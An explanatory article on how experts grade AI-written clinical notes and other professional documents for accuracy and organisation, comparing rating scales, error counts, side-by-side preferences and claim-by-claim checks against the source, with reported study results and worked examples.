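# How experts grade AI-written professional documents for accuracy and organisation, and how far the grades can be trusted

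## What is graded when experts review AI-written documents

Large language models, programs trained on text to write new text when instructed, now draft many documents that professionals used to write themselves. A common example in medicine is the visit note, the doctor's record of an appointment. A tool called an ambient scribe transcribes the consultation and writes the note from the transcript. Models also draft discharge summaries, which describe a hospital stay for the patient's next doctor, and clinical study reports, in which a drug company tells a regulator how it ran a trial and what the trial found. Lawyers use models to draft memos, and companies use them to draft financial reports. In an expert review, people qualified in the field read and grade these drafts. Most published measurements are of clinical notes.

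A mistake in any of these documents can spread, because a named professional signs the text and takes responsibility for it, and other people then act on it without having seen what it was based on. Fortune (2025) reported on a patient of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) who had tonsillitis but whose AI-written summary listed likely angina due to coronary artery disease. The summary went into the patient's record, and the patient was later invited to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of it.

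### Accuracy and organisation

Content accuracy is how closely a document's statements agree with the source material and how fully the document covers what matters in it. The source may be a recording, a patient's record, a table of trial data, a statute or a company filing. Organisation is how well the document is ordered and divided under headings, and how easy it is to follow.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A woman sees her doctor about her blood pressure. She mentions that penicillin once made her face swell. The doctor tells her to go up to 5 mg a day of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, and to have blood taken in two weeks. The scribe drafts this:

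> Reason for visit: Review of raised blood pressure.
>
> Allergies: None known.
>
> Examination: Blood pressure 158/94.
>
> Plan: Increase ramipril to 10 mg once daily and repeat bloods in two weeks.

The note is well organised. Each fact is under the heading where the next doctor would look for it, and the plan is one readable line. But two of the four lines are wrong, and either error could hurt the patient. A grader who had only the note would have no reason to take marks off for accuracy, because 10 mg is an ordinary dose of ramipril and many patients have no known allergies. The grader has to check the note against the recording to find the errors.

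AI scribes have made both kinds of mistake. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of a scribe that takes medication histories from video, the tool recorded an allergy to prawns as nil known and a 145 mg product as 160 mg. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage, because the scribe had dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination".

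False content sometimes appears in a section that a well-organised note is expected to have. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes produced notes of telephone calls that included a physical examination. In one of those calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash.

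A careful reader can catch some content errors from the page alone. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch-language scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, "plant care", and that a heart clinic's draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer treatment. Both errors look suspicious even without the recording, but a reader would need it to catch a wrong dose that was plausible.

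Graders cannot assume that AI-written text is well organised, either. *For the record*, a review of the medical and dental literature, reports that AI-generated notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them, although the notes can contain errors large enough to change a patient's treatment. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison with the opposite result, in which thirty raters marked notes from eleven scribe products below human notes on every quality they scored. The comparison was blinded, meaning that raters were not told whether a person or a model had written each note, so that their opinions about AI in general could not affect the marks.

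Evaluators have focused mostly on content. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, reviewed the forms that human graders use for medical summaries and sorted the criteria into seven categories. Only one, fluency, is about how the text reads, and they note that evaluators often assume it is adequate.

### Four kinds of error

Auditors who check a document against its source need categories for the errors they find. Hose and colleagues proposed a widely cited set in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (2025). Biro, Handley and colleagues applied it to two commercial AI scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025). They made scripts from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A medical resident read the doctor's part and a researcher read the patient's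 with the scribes running, which produced 22 draft notes per product. The residents then looked for errors, and two reviewers classified each one.

| Class | Meaning | Example from the audit | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | An ear examination with no mention of which ear | 55 | 33 |
| Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant information appears | A drug for flare-ups, when the patient had not spoken of any | 3 | 7 |
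| Wrong output | Information is incorrect | The wrong test linked to the contrast agent | 4 | 6 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Information is correct but does not suit the clinical context | Steroid injections dwelt on at length where they did not matter | 4 | 15 |

Researchers often use "hallucination" for any statement that the source does not support, whether the model invented it or garbled something real. Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to notice, because they have to recall the missing detail from the visit, whereas for an addition or a wrong output they only have to recognise an error in the text.

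Misplaced text is true, so an error count that includes it mixes accuracy with relevance and organisation. With all four classes of error counted, the two products look nearly the same, with 66 errors for product A and 61 for product B. Without misplaced text, the figures are 62 and 46. A hospital that cares chiefly about false and missing facts would prefer B, at least on this small sample, but one that wants notes its doctors can read quickly might hesitate.

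Ontario's auditor general found the same kinds of failure in 2026 when reviewing tests in which 20 approved scribe products each processed two simulated consultations. According to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine products invented patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian healthcare, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the tests dated from 2024 and that newer systems are better. He is right about the date, so the tests do not measure the products now on sale. But Fox and colleagues found at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes they generated in June and August 2026. They used AI models to try to refute each error and counted only those that were not refuted. A physician on the team checked 21 of these errors without knowing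 their status and upheld 20.

Graders usually rate the severity of errors as well as counting them, because a count alone gives a missing allergy the same weight as a missing hobby. Severity means the harm an error could do if nobody corrected it. Hose and colleagues assessed 66 scribe errors (apparently the same 66 as product A's) on a three-level scale and rated 55% low, 45% moderate and none high. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise as minor.

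Their results show why both the count and the grade matter. Doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes and graded 44% of them major. They graded only 17% of omissions major, but there were 1,712 omissions, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The model was GPT-4, which has long been superseded, and Fox and colleagues describe the work as vendor-affiliated, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The grading rule is still in use. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, applies it to discharge summaries, where 10 of 19 hallucinations were graded major.

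### Evaluating a system and signing a document

Professionals read AI drafts for two purposes. In an evaluation, graders take a sample of documents and estimate how often the system goes wrong, so that a hospital or a company can decide whether to buy it, keep it or change it. At sign-off, one professional reads one draft, corrects it and takes responsibility for it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires both separately: users must review and approve each output, and the organisation must keep auditing its clinical documentation.

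Evaluations normally grade uncorrected drafts, so they are only partial evidence about the documents that people sign. The number of errors that reach the record also depends on the person signing, who works under different conditions from the graders. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, searched the transcript for relevant information the note had left out, and passed disagreements to a senior clinician. A doctor who signs notes at the end of a clinic may be relying on memory after seeing several other patients. Sign-off can also fail for reasons unrelated to reading, which grades of drafts can't predict. In the case that Fortune reported, the person handling the summary had been working on an updated version, got distracted and saved the original by mistake.

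It is also hard to infer how good a system is from what signers report. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and graded 356 of their own drafts, rating harm from 0 to 5. This method takes little effort, and the graders had been in the room, so they may know things that a transcript does not contain. But a physician who has forgotten a detail will not report it as missing. In another rollout study, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the clinicians audited themselves and judged the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submission. That judgement covers the scribe and the checking together, so it is weak evidence about either alone.

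Falk defended the Ontario programme by saying that every serious deployment assumes clinician review, but it is unclear how much review takes place. The province had not made sure that clinicians checked the notes. CP24 (2026) reported that the auditor had found no requirement for users to confirm that they had checked a note, and that it recommended making confirmation a mandatory part of the software.

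Sign-off can also lead to the deletion of the evidence needed to grade a note's accuracy. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record. It also allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. There are good privacy reasons for deleting them, but without them reviewers can still grade how well a note is organised and can do little to check its accuracy.

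### Why people do the grading

Expert time is scarce and expensive, and computer scientists have long scored generated text automatically. The usual automatic methods compare the text with a reference document, which is treated as the right answer and is most often written by a person. Human graders sometimes use a reference too. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers treated the emergency clinician's original note as the truth and looked for departures from it. But a reference can be wrong, and Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. A model's text may therefore differ from the reference because the model is right.

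Croxford and colleagues call ROUGE-L the current gold standard among automatic measures for summaries. It compares two texts using the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the common balanced form of the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), which ranges from 0 to 1.

The score can rank a note with the wrong dose above a correct note that is worded differently. Suppose the reference for the ramipril line is "increase ramipril to 5 mg once daily and repeat bloods in two weeks", which is 13 words. The scribe's version doubles the dose to 10 mg but changes only one word, so the longest shared sequence, *L*, is 12 words and the score is 24/26, or 0.92. A correct note might read "ramipril up to 5 mg each day, blood tests again in a fortnight". That is also 13 words, but the longest shared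 sequence is "ramipril to 5 mg in", so *L* is 5 and the score is 10/26, or 0.38.

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing on a larger scale. The researchers had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time, so that some rewrites contained a dangerous error and others only a harmless difference. Clinicians checked all 400 pairs. On a scale of 100, ROUGE-L scores averaged 87.90 for the dangerous rewrites and 65.95 for the harmless ones. Part of that gap arose because the researchers deliberately left more unchanged text around the dangerous errors. That choice less easily explains the average of 95.84 for errors in size or distance, such as a 3 cm mass becoming a 9 cm one. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context instead of matching them exactly, separated the two groups no better, averaging 97.31 for the dangerous rewrites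 and 92.99 for the harmless ones.

Researchers still report these scores, but rarely on their own. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports ROUGE-L and BERTScore alongside grades from a language model. The model split each output into up to 60 claims and labelled each one as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the clinician's own text.

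## Choosing between rating scales, error counts and side-by-side comparison

The same graders, reading the same documents, can favour different authors depending on whether they are asked to use a rating scale, an error count or a side-by-side comparison. On a rating scale, they give each document points for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. In an error count, they mark individual mistakes and usually classify them, as the auditors of the two commercial scribes did. In a side-by-side comparison, they read two versions of a document and say which is better.

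### Rating scales

Researchers who grade clinical notes often use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Graders score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, where 1 means the note does not have the quality at all and 5 means it has the quality to an extreme degree.

| Item | What earns a top score | Content or form | Does the grader need the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | The latest results and advice are there | Content | Yes |
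| Accurate | Nothing in the note is incorrect | Content | Yes |
| Thorough | Every issue that matters to the patient is there | Content | Yes |
| Internally consistent | No part contradicts or ignores another | Content | No |
| Useful | The information is relevant and valuable | Both | Partly |
| Synthesised | The author understands the patient's condition and can plan care | Both | Partly |
| Organised | The structure helps the reader follow the patient's course | Form | No |
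| Comprehensible | The language is clear and unambiguous | Form | No |
| Succinct | The note is brief and does not repeat itself | Form | No |

Only three of the nine items depend directly on the source, so a grader who never opened the recording could still fill in most of the form. Adding up the items makes this worse, because accuracy then carries only one ninth of the weight. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) reported such totals, which run from 9 to 45. The tidy note with the wrong ramipril dose could score 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, for a total of 41. A correct note with 5 for accuracy and 4 for everything else would get 37.

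The form was also built for notes written by people. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (Stetson, Bakken and colleagues, 2012) had 31 physicians score admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. It compared the totals with the physicians' general impressions of the same notes and measured how well the physicians agreed with one another. Neither test shows whether graders who use the form catch errors. Some items are hard to apply even to human-written notes. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* dropped "up-to-date" because the study had not collected the patients' other recent notes, and "useful" because the researchers could not pin down what "extremely relevant" meant.

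### A scale adapted to language models

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced a version for summaries written by language models, the PDSQI-9. The developers, from the University of Wisconsin, the health-records software company Epic Systems and other institutions, designed it for summaries that combine several earlier notes for a doctor who is about to see the patient. They removed "up-to-date" and "consistent", which they thought other items could cover, and added one item on whether citations link each statement to the note it came from and another on whether the summary uses stigmatising language.

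Nearly every score also has a written description, so graders do not have to decide for themselves what a 3 means. A summary gets 5 for thoroughness if it leaves out nothing relevant, 3 if it leaves out one fact the doctor needs to act, and 1 if it leaves out more than one. For organisation, it gets 5 if its statements are logically ordered and grouped, 4 if only one of these is true, and 3 if the model kept the arrangement of the original notes. A summary that repeats a doctor's mistake from the notes still counts as accurate, so the accuracy item measures agreement with the notes, not medical truth.

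These descriptions make the scale more like an error count, but one that stops after very few errors. A document missing two facts gets the same thoroughness score, 1, as a document missing ten.

To test the form, the team generated 200 summaries, half of them with GPT-4o and half with two smaller models. They instructed the models to put errors into many of the summaries so that scores would cover the whole range. Seven physicians trained on shared examples and then completed 779 ratings, which took about ten minutes each. Junior and senior physicians gave similar scores. Croxford, Gao and colleagues have since had language models fill in the same form (*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, 2025).

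The physicians' agreement looks strong or moderate depending on the statistic. The team reported an intraclass correlation of 0.867 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575, and on both measures 1 is perfect agreement. The intraclass correlation, in the form they used, describes the reliability of the whole panel's average score, in which one physician's strictness and another's leniency partly cancel out. Alpha describes how closely individual physicians agree, adjusted for chance. If the average of *k* graders has reliability *R*, a standard formula estimates one grader's reliability as *R*/(*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*). With five graders and an *R* of 0.867, this gives about 0.57, very close to the alpha. For a hospital with only one grader per document, the lower figure is the better guide.

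Agreement also varied a lot by item. Alpha was 0.765 for citations and 0.663 for succinctness, but only 0.394 for accuracy and 0.400 for organisation. It was lowest for comprehensibility, at 0.146, partly because the models wrote so fluently that most summaries scored near the top and differed little.

The scores for organisation, citations, succinctness and usefulness tended to rise and fall together, while accuracy varied almost independently of them. This is a good reason to report accuracy separately from the total. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the researchers had told GPT-4o to follow random combinations of good and bad instructions, which would weaken the correlations between qualities.

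### A scale in use: AI notes against specialists' notes

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used a modified PDQI-9 to compare notes by an AI scribe with notes by specialists. Some of the team worked for Suki, the company that makes the scribe. The study used recordings of 97 outpatient visits from October 2024, in five specialties. For each visit, the scribe wrote one note, and a specialist who had not been there wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from the specialty then graded both notes against the recording and transcript. The reviewers knew the writers only as "Model 1" and "Model 2", so they had no reason to think that a person had written either note.

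The reviewers scored two new items and eight of the original ones, leaving out "up-to-date". The table lists the items from the scribe's best result against the specialists to its worst, followed by the average.

| Item | AI note | Specialist's note | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 4.22 | 3.80 | +0.43 | <0.001 |
| Organised | 4.19 | 4.01 | +0.18 | 0.03 |
| Comprehensible | 4.26 | 4.19 | +0.06 | 0.38 |
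| Useful | 4.05 | 4.03 | +0.02 | 0.80 |
| Fair (free of prejudice) | 4.83 | 4.82 | +0.01 | 0.70 |
| Appropriate for specialty | 4.29 | 4.38 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Synthesised | 4.09 | 4.22 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.13 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Internally consistent | 4.31 | 4.47 | −0.16 | 0.004 |
| Succinct | 3.72 | 4.40 | −0.67 | <0.001 |
| Average | 4.20 | 4.25 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

(The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of note were really equal. Some differences look slightly off because of rounding.)

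The averages are nearly useless here because the AI notes were much wordier but noticeably more complete, and these two large differences mostly cancel out. The accuracy row is not much more informative. It shows a gap of only 0.15 points, but on a separate yes-or-no question, reviewers reported that 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes had an inaccuracy that was a hallucination. A reader who saw only 3.98 out of 5 for accuracy would probably not guess that almost a third of the notes contained something the source did not support.

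The 20% is more surprising. Specialists wrote those notes to serve as the reference, with the full recording available, yet reviewers found unsupported statements in one note out of five. The specialists may have added or garbled details when writing up the consultations. Reviewers may also have marked some reasonable inferences as inventions, in which case the 31% is too high as well. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and either way a specialist's note is not an error-free standard. The comparison is much better evidence that the scribe hallucinated in more notes than these specialists did, by 11 percentage points, than that 31% is the scribe's true rate.

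This result may not hold for other specialists, because only one person per specialty wrote the reference notes. Both reviewers in obstetrics and gynaecology clearly preferred the specialist's notes, while all six in general medicine, orthopaedics and cardiology more often preferred the scribe's. These differences may be due more to how the five specialists write than to their branches of medicine.

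Overall, the reviewers preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the specialist's in 39%, although they had given the specialists' notes higher average scores and found fewer hallucinations in them. Perhaps completeness mattered more to them than it did in the average score, which weights ten items equally. They may also have forgiven errors they had just marked, because a doctor can quickly delete a false sentence. Palm and colleagues did not ask the reviewers for their reasons, but called for qualitative research on how physicians weigh thoroughness against brevity.

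The paired design protected the comparison from differences in how strictly reviewers graded. One cardiology reviewer marked everything lower than the other reviewers did, and the two cardiologists agreed poorly about organisation. A strict grader lowers the scores of both notes in a pair, so the difference between them remains. The same strictness would distort any comparison of cardiology's scores with another department's.

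### Error counts

The yes-or-no question in that study shows whether a note has a hallucination, but not how many it has or how bad they are. An error count gives the number of errors and records the location, type and severity of each, so a developer can look for the cause and a hospital can see how many errors might have hurt someone.

Error counts measure only errors, so a note with no false statements or omissions has a count of zero even if it is very badly organised. Counts also depend on length. If one scribe makes two errors in a 40-sentence note and another makes one error in a 10-sentence note on the same visit, the first has more errors per note but fewer per sentence. Reporting errors both per note and per sentence avoids this problem.

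Some evaluators save effort by having an expert correct the draft and then measuring how much the text changed. Croxford and colleagues describe the usual measure, Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It is a reasonable guide to the amount of editing but a poor guide to how dangerous the errors were. Correcting the ramipril dose from 10 mg to 5 mg takes two character changes, while rewording a clumsy sentence may take fifty.

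Graders who look for errors can judge a document as a whole or piece by piece. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on short answers to 100 real medical questions from patients. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians graded the answers, three per answer, for correctness, for relevance to the question and for whether they communicated risks. In one condition they rated the whole answer, and in the other they rated up to six of its sentences, one at a time. Both conditions used a five-point scale, so the study isolates the effect of grading sentence by sentence but is not strictly a test of error counting.

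The effect on agreement depended on what they were grading. The figures below are Randolph's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges come from two ways of processing the sentence ratings.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

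Bologna and colleagues think that a grader can judge whether a sentence is correct by reading it alone, whereas relevance depends on how the sentences work together. Risks were hard to grade both sentence by sentence and across the whole answer, because the grader has to think of what the answer should have contained.

The gain for correctness is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Nearly every sentence got a good mark, with averages between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1, and graders who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never pick out the same faulty sentence. Randolph's kappa does not correct for this because it bases the agreement expected from guessing only on the number of possible answers, which makes it one third when there are three options.

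The physicians' average correctness score rose from 0.78 when graders rated whole answers to 0.99 when they rated individual sentences, while GPT-4's rose from 0.92 to 0.98 and Llama's stayed at 0.93. The physicians had written the shortest answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders of whole answers mistook length and elaboration for correctness. If so, whole-document grading is biased towards wordy systems, which is a serious fault when one of the competitors is a language model. But some of the physicians' rise may come from unpenalised omissions, because a grader who looks at one sentence at a time cannot take marks off for what the answer leaves out. Graders who mark a clinical note by sentence therefore also need to search the source separately for missing facts, as the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study did.

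Sentence marking took about 460 seconds per answer, against 240 for whole-answer grading. Marking only three sentences took about as long as whole-answer grading, and the scores correlated strongly with those from six sentences. This shortcut suits estimates of a system's average quality, but it would be a bad way to check a single note before signing it, because the sample may miss a dangerous sentence.

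### Side-by-side comparison

In a side-by-side comparison, graders choose which of two reports they would rather have instead of deciding whether each deserves a 3 or a 4. The best-known example outside medicine is *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI that covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to contribute tasks from their own work, along with the finished products. These include legal and financial documents, as well as spreadsheets, slides and some audio and video.

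For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the expert's product with those of AI models. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled products, then ranked the products and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders rated the work of the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases.

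The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not edit the text. Experts may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person. The name of Grok, xAI's model, occasionally appeared in its responses.

The written reasons are the most useful part, because a preference alone does not show whether the winner was more accurate or just better looking. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped these reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy and Claude on layout and appearance. Claude came first overall, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did better on plain text, which has little layout, winning 22% of comparisons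 while Claude won 14%. For PDF files, Claude won 46%. The tasks behind the two formats came from different occupations, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

An experiment with GPT-5's instructions supports the same conclusion. The researchers told the model to check its work rigorously, view its pages as images and fix anything cut off or overlapping. Stray black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Most of the instructions concerned appearance, though they also asked for correct content. An evaluator who saw only the higher win rate could easily conclude that the model had become better at the job itself.

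A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. When other experts regraded GPT-5's losing products, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of cases, the second expert thought the model should have won. This is consistent with the 71% agreement between graders in the main test, where picking winners at random would give 50%. A document with a dangerous mistake can still win if the alternative is worse, but the researchers regraded only the losses, so nobody knows how many winning products contained such a mistake.

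Later versions have mostly replaced the human graders with language models. In GDPval-AA, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a language model picks the winner. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the test has reported scores since June 2026 on an Elo scale, the rating system from chess, with the human experts' work set at about 1,000 points. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also reuses the tasks with a model as judge, and found that three judge models agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. Artificial Analysis has since partly returned to separate scores. Its newer test of office work, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, compares products on task success, analytical quality and presentation quality, then combines the results.

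### Matching the form to the question

An evaluation can use more than one form of grading, as Palm and colleagues did, if it reports each result separately. The table applies to graders who have the source in front of them.

| Question | Form | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the system get facts wrong or omit important ones? | Error count with severity grades, plus a search of the source for omissions | Whether the document is easy to use |
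| Which qualities of the document need work? | Rating scale with a description for each score, reported item by item | How many errors there are, and where |
| Is the document relevant to its reader? | Rating of the whole document | Which passages are at fault |
| Which of two versions would professionals rather have? | Blinded side-by-side comparison with written reasons | Whether either version is safe to use |

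## Checking a clinical document against its source, claim by claim

To count the errors in a clinical note, a grader has to compare it with its source twice, in opposite directions. Reading from the note to the source turns up statements that are wrong or invented, and reading from the source to the note turns up what is missing. Researchers differ on the details, but a full check has five steps:

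1. Split the note into claims, each small enough to be simply true or false.
2. For each claim, find the passage of the source that bears on it.
3. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or not in the source.
4. Start again from the source and list the facts that the note should contain, then mark those that are missing.
5. Grade the severity of each error.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman phones her doctor because it burns when she passes urine. The recording contains eight facts that belong in the note, and an AI scribe's draft makes seven claims.

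| Fact in the recording | Claim in the note | Label | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning for three days | Same | Supported | |
| No fever | Same | Supported | |
| Not pregnant | Same | Supported | |
| Allergic to penicillin | Same | Supported | |
| Kidney infection last year | None | Missing | Major |
| Trimethoprim (an antibiotic), 200 mg twice a day | Trimethoprim, 100 mg twice a day | Contradicted | Major |
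| Take it for three days | Same | Supported | |
| Ring back if fever or back pain starts | None | Missing | Minor |
| None | Abdomen soft, not tender | Not in the source | Major |

The source supports five of the seven claims, or 71%, and the note correctly captures five of the eight facts, or 62.5%. The first figure indicates how far a reader can trust what is in the note, and the second indicates how much of the consultation it covers. A bad note can still score well on either measure. A note that recorded only the penicillin allergy would score 100% on the first and 12.5% on the second. Adding ten more invented findings to the original note would lower the first figure and leave the second unchanged.

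The halved dose lowers both figures, because it is a false claim and the note also misses the correct dose. The examination, which nobody could have done by telephone, lowers only the first figure. A word-for-word copy of the call would score 100% on both but would be a bad note, so the two figures together don't measure everything a reader needs.

The severity grades depend on clinical judgement. The halved dose could leave the infection untreated, and the invented examination could lead the next doctor to believe that someone had already felt the patient's abdomen. The missing advice about ringing back is minor here because the patient heard it herself, but a grader thinking about a later complaint might grade it as more serious.

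### Splitting and labelling

The percentages depend on how the grader splits the text. If "burning" and "for three days" count as separate claims, the example scores six out of eight (75%) and six out of nine (67%), although the note has not changed. Often there is no single right way to split a text. The instructions to graders in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021) describe a sample text as containing "(arguably) 4 facts". Language models, which do the splitting in many larger studies, are no more consistent. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which some models produced up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Comparing percentages from two evaluations is therefore risky unless the same person or program split both sets of notes. The number of errors is steadier, and in the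 example it is four under either split.

Graders could label whole sentences instead of splitting them into claims, but a sentence can be half right. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tried both methods in *VeriFact*. They needed human labels to test an automated claim checker they were building, so 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians on each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. On AI-written summaries, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of single claims and 84.7% of whole sentences. On human-written summaries, they agreed on 73.3% and 66.6%. About a fifth of the sentences in the human-written summaries could not be true or false, mostly because they were fragments or too vague.

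Splitting sentences into claims also introduces errors. One AI-written sentence listed several tests, then several conditions they had ruled out. The splitting program paired a test with the wrong condition, producing the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had ruled out an infection around the eyes, which that scan cannot do.

The three clinicians rarely all agreed that a particular claim was wrong. Among claims that at least one of them had marked "not supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. Selecting claims this way is bound to lower agreement. But when one clinician differs from the other two, only one of the three pairs agrees, so a rate near 33% means that the three were rarely unanimous about these claims.

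Vague definitions may be partly to blame. Chung and colleagues used "not supported" both for contradictions and for claims that were partly right. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, written for a language model but just as usable by people, are stricter. Certainty counts as part of the claim, so a note that changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", or the reverse, contradicts its source. A plausible claim that is absent from the source does not count as supported, and the grader may not use medical knowledge to fill the gap.

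This strictness matters in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors who tried a commercial summary tool found that it had described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe. A lenient grader could pass that claim because the patient does have aortic stenosis, but the severity affects treatment.

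### Finding what is missing

Omissions are harder to find than additions because nothing in the document shows what is missing. The grader has to go through the whole source again, and someone has to decide which details mattered, since most of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) shows why it is hard to judge which omissions matter, using the example of a patient who loves iceberg lettuce. This detail is trivial unless the doctor suspects infection with *Listeria*, a food-borne bacterium, in which case it may be the most important clue in the conversation. The method has GPT-4 list the facts in a conversation and mark those that a summary of the patient's history wholly or partly leaves out. The model also lists up to ten possible diagnoses and grades each fact by its importance to them. The penalty is 1 point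 for omitting a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other.

A second score ensures that omitting a clue to an unlikely diagnosis is still penalised. For each diagnosis, the model groups facts that point to the same underlying process, and each fact in a group of *k* scores 1/*k*. If fever is one of three signs of inflammation, omitting it adds a third of a point, because the other two signs would still alert the doctor. Omitting lettuce adds a full point if it is the only clue to *Listeria*. The penalty for each omitted fact is the highest of its scores, and the summary's total is the sum of these penalties.

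In one example, a patient with heart failure complains of tiredness, and the summary omits five facts. Her low haemoglobin has a weight of 1 and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness have 0.1 each, so the total is 1.8. Many doctors would object to the weight given to the absence of breathlessness. It matters much more than the cheeseburgers, because breathlessness, especially when lying flat, is a classic sign of worsening heart failure, and this patient also had swollen legs.

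Three doctors checked 330 facts and agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The 89.3% figure is probably too high, because on every question except the first the doctors saw the model's answer and only decided whether to change it. Schumacher and colleagues tested eight language models, and weighting omissions by importance ranked them in the same order as a plain count, with an average penalty of about 0.65 per omission for each model. Weights are more useful for comparing individual notes, where one critical omission can matter more than five trivial ones.

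Before anyone graded a draft, Grolleau and colleagues had senior physicians read the original discharge summaries of 30 patients and choose three facts from each that a good summary must not omit, such as a new diagnosis or an appointment to remove a skin cancer. Graders then only had to check whether each fact was present. This method is quick, and the AI draft cannot influence the choice of facts. But three facts are very few for a hospital stay of several days, and only five of the 90 concerned follow-up. The list also can't include anything missing from the original summary. Even with such narrow questions, agreement between one physician and the majority of six others averaged only 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

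Another option is to ask whether doctors would have included the fact themselves. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. They compared these with notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same patients, and in 21 of 36 cases the doctor had left out the same item. Song and colleagues concluded that the items were probably not very important. That may be right, but doctors in a hurry also leave out things that matter, so common practice is a weak standard for safety.

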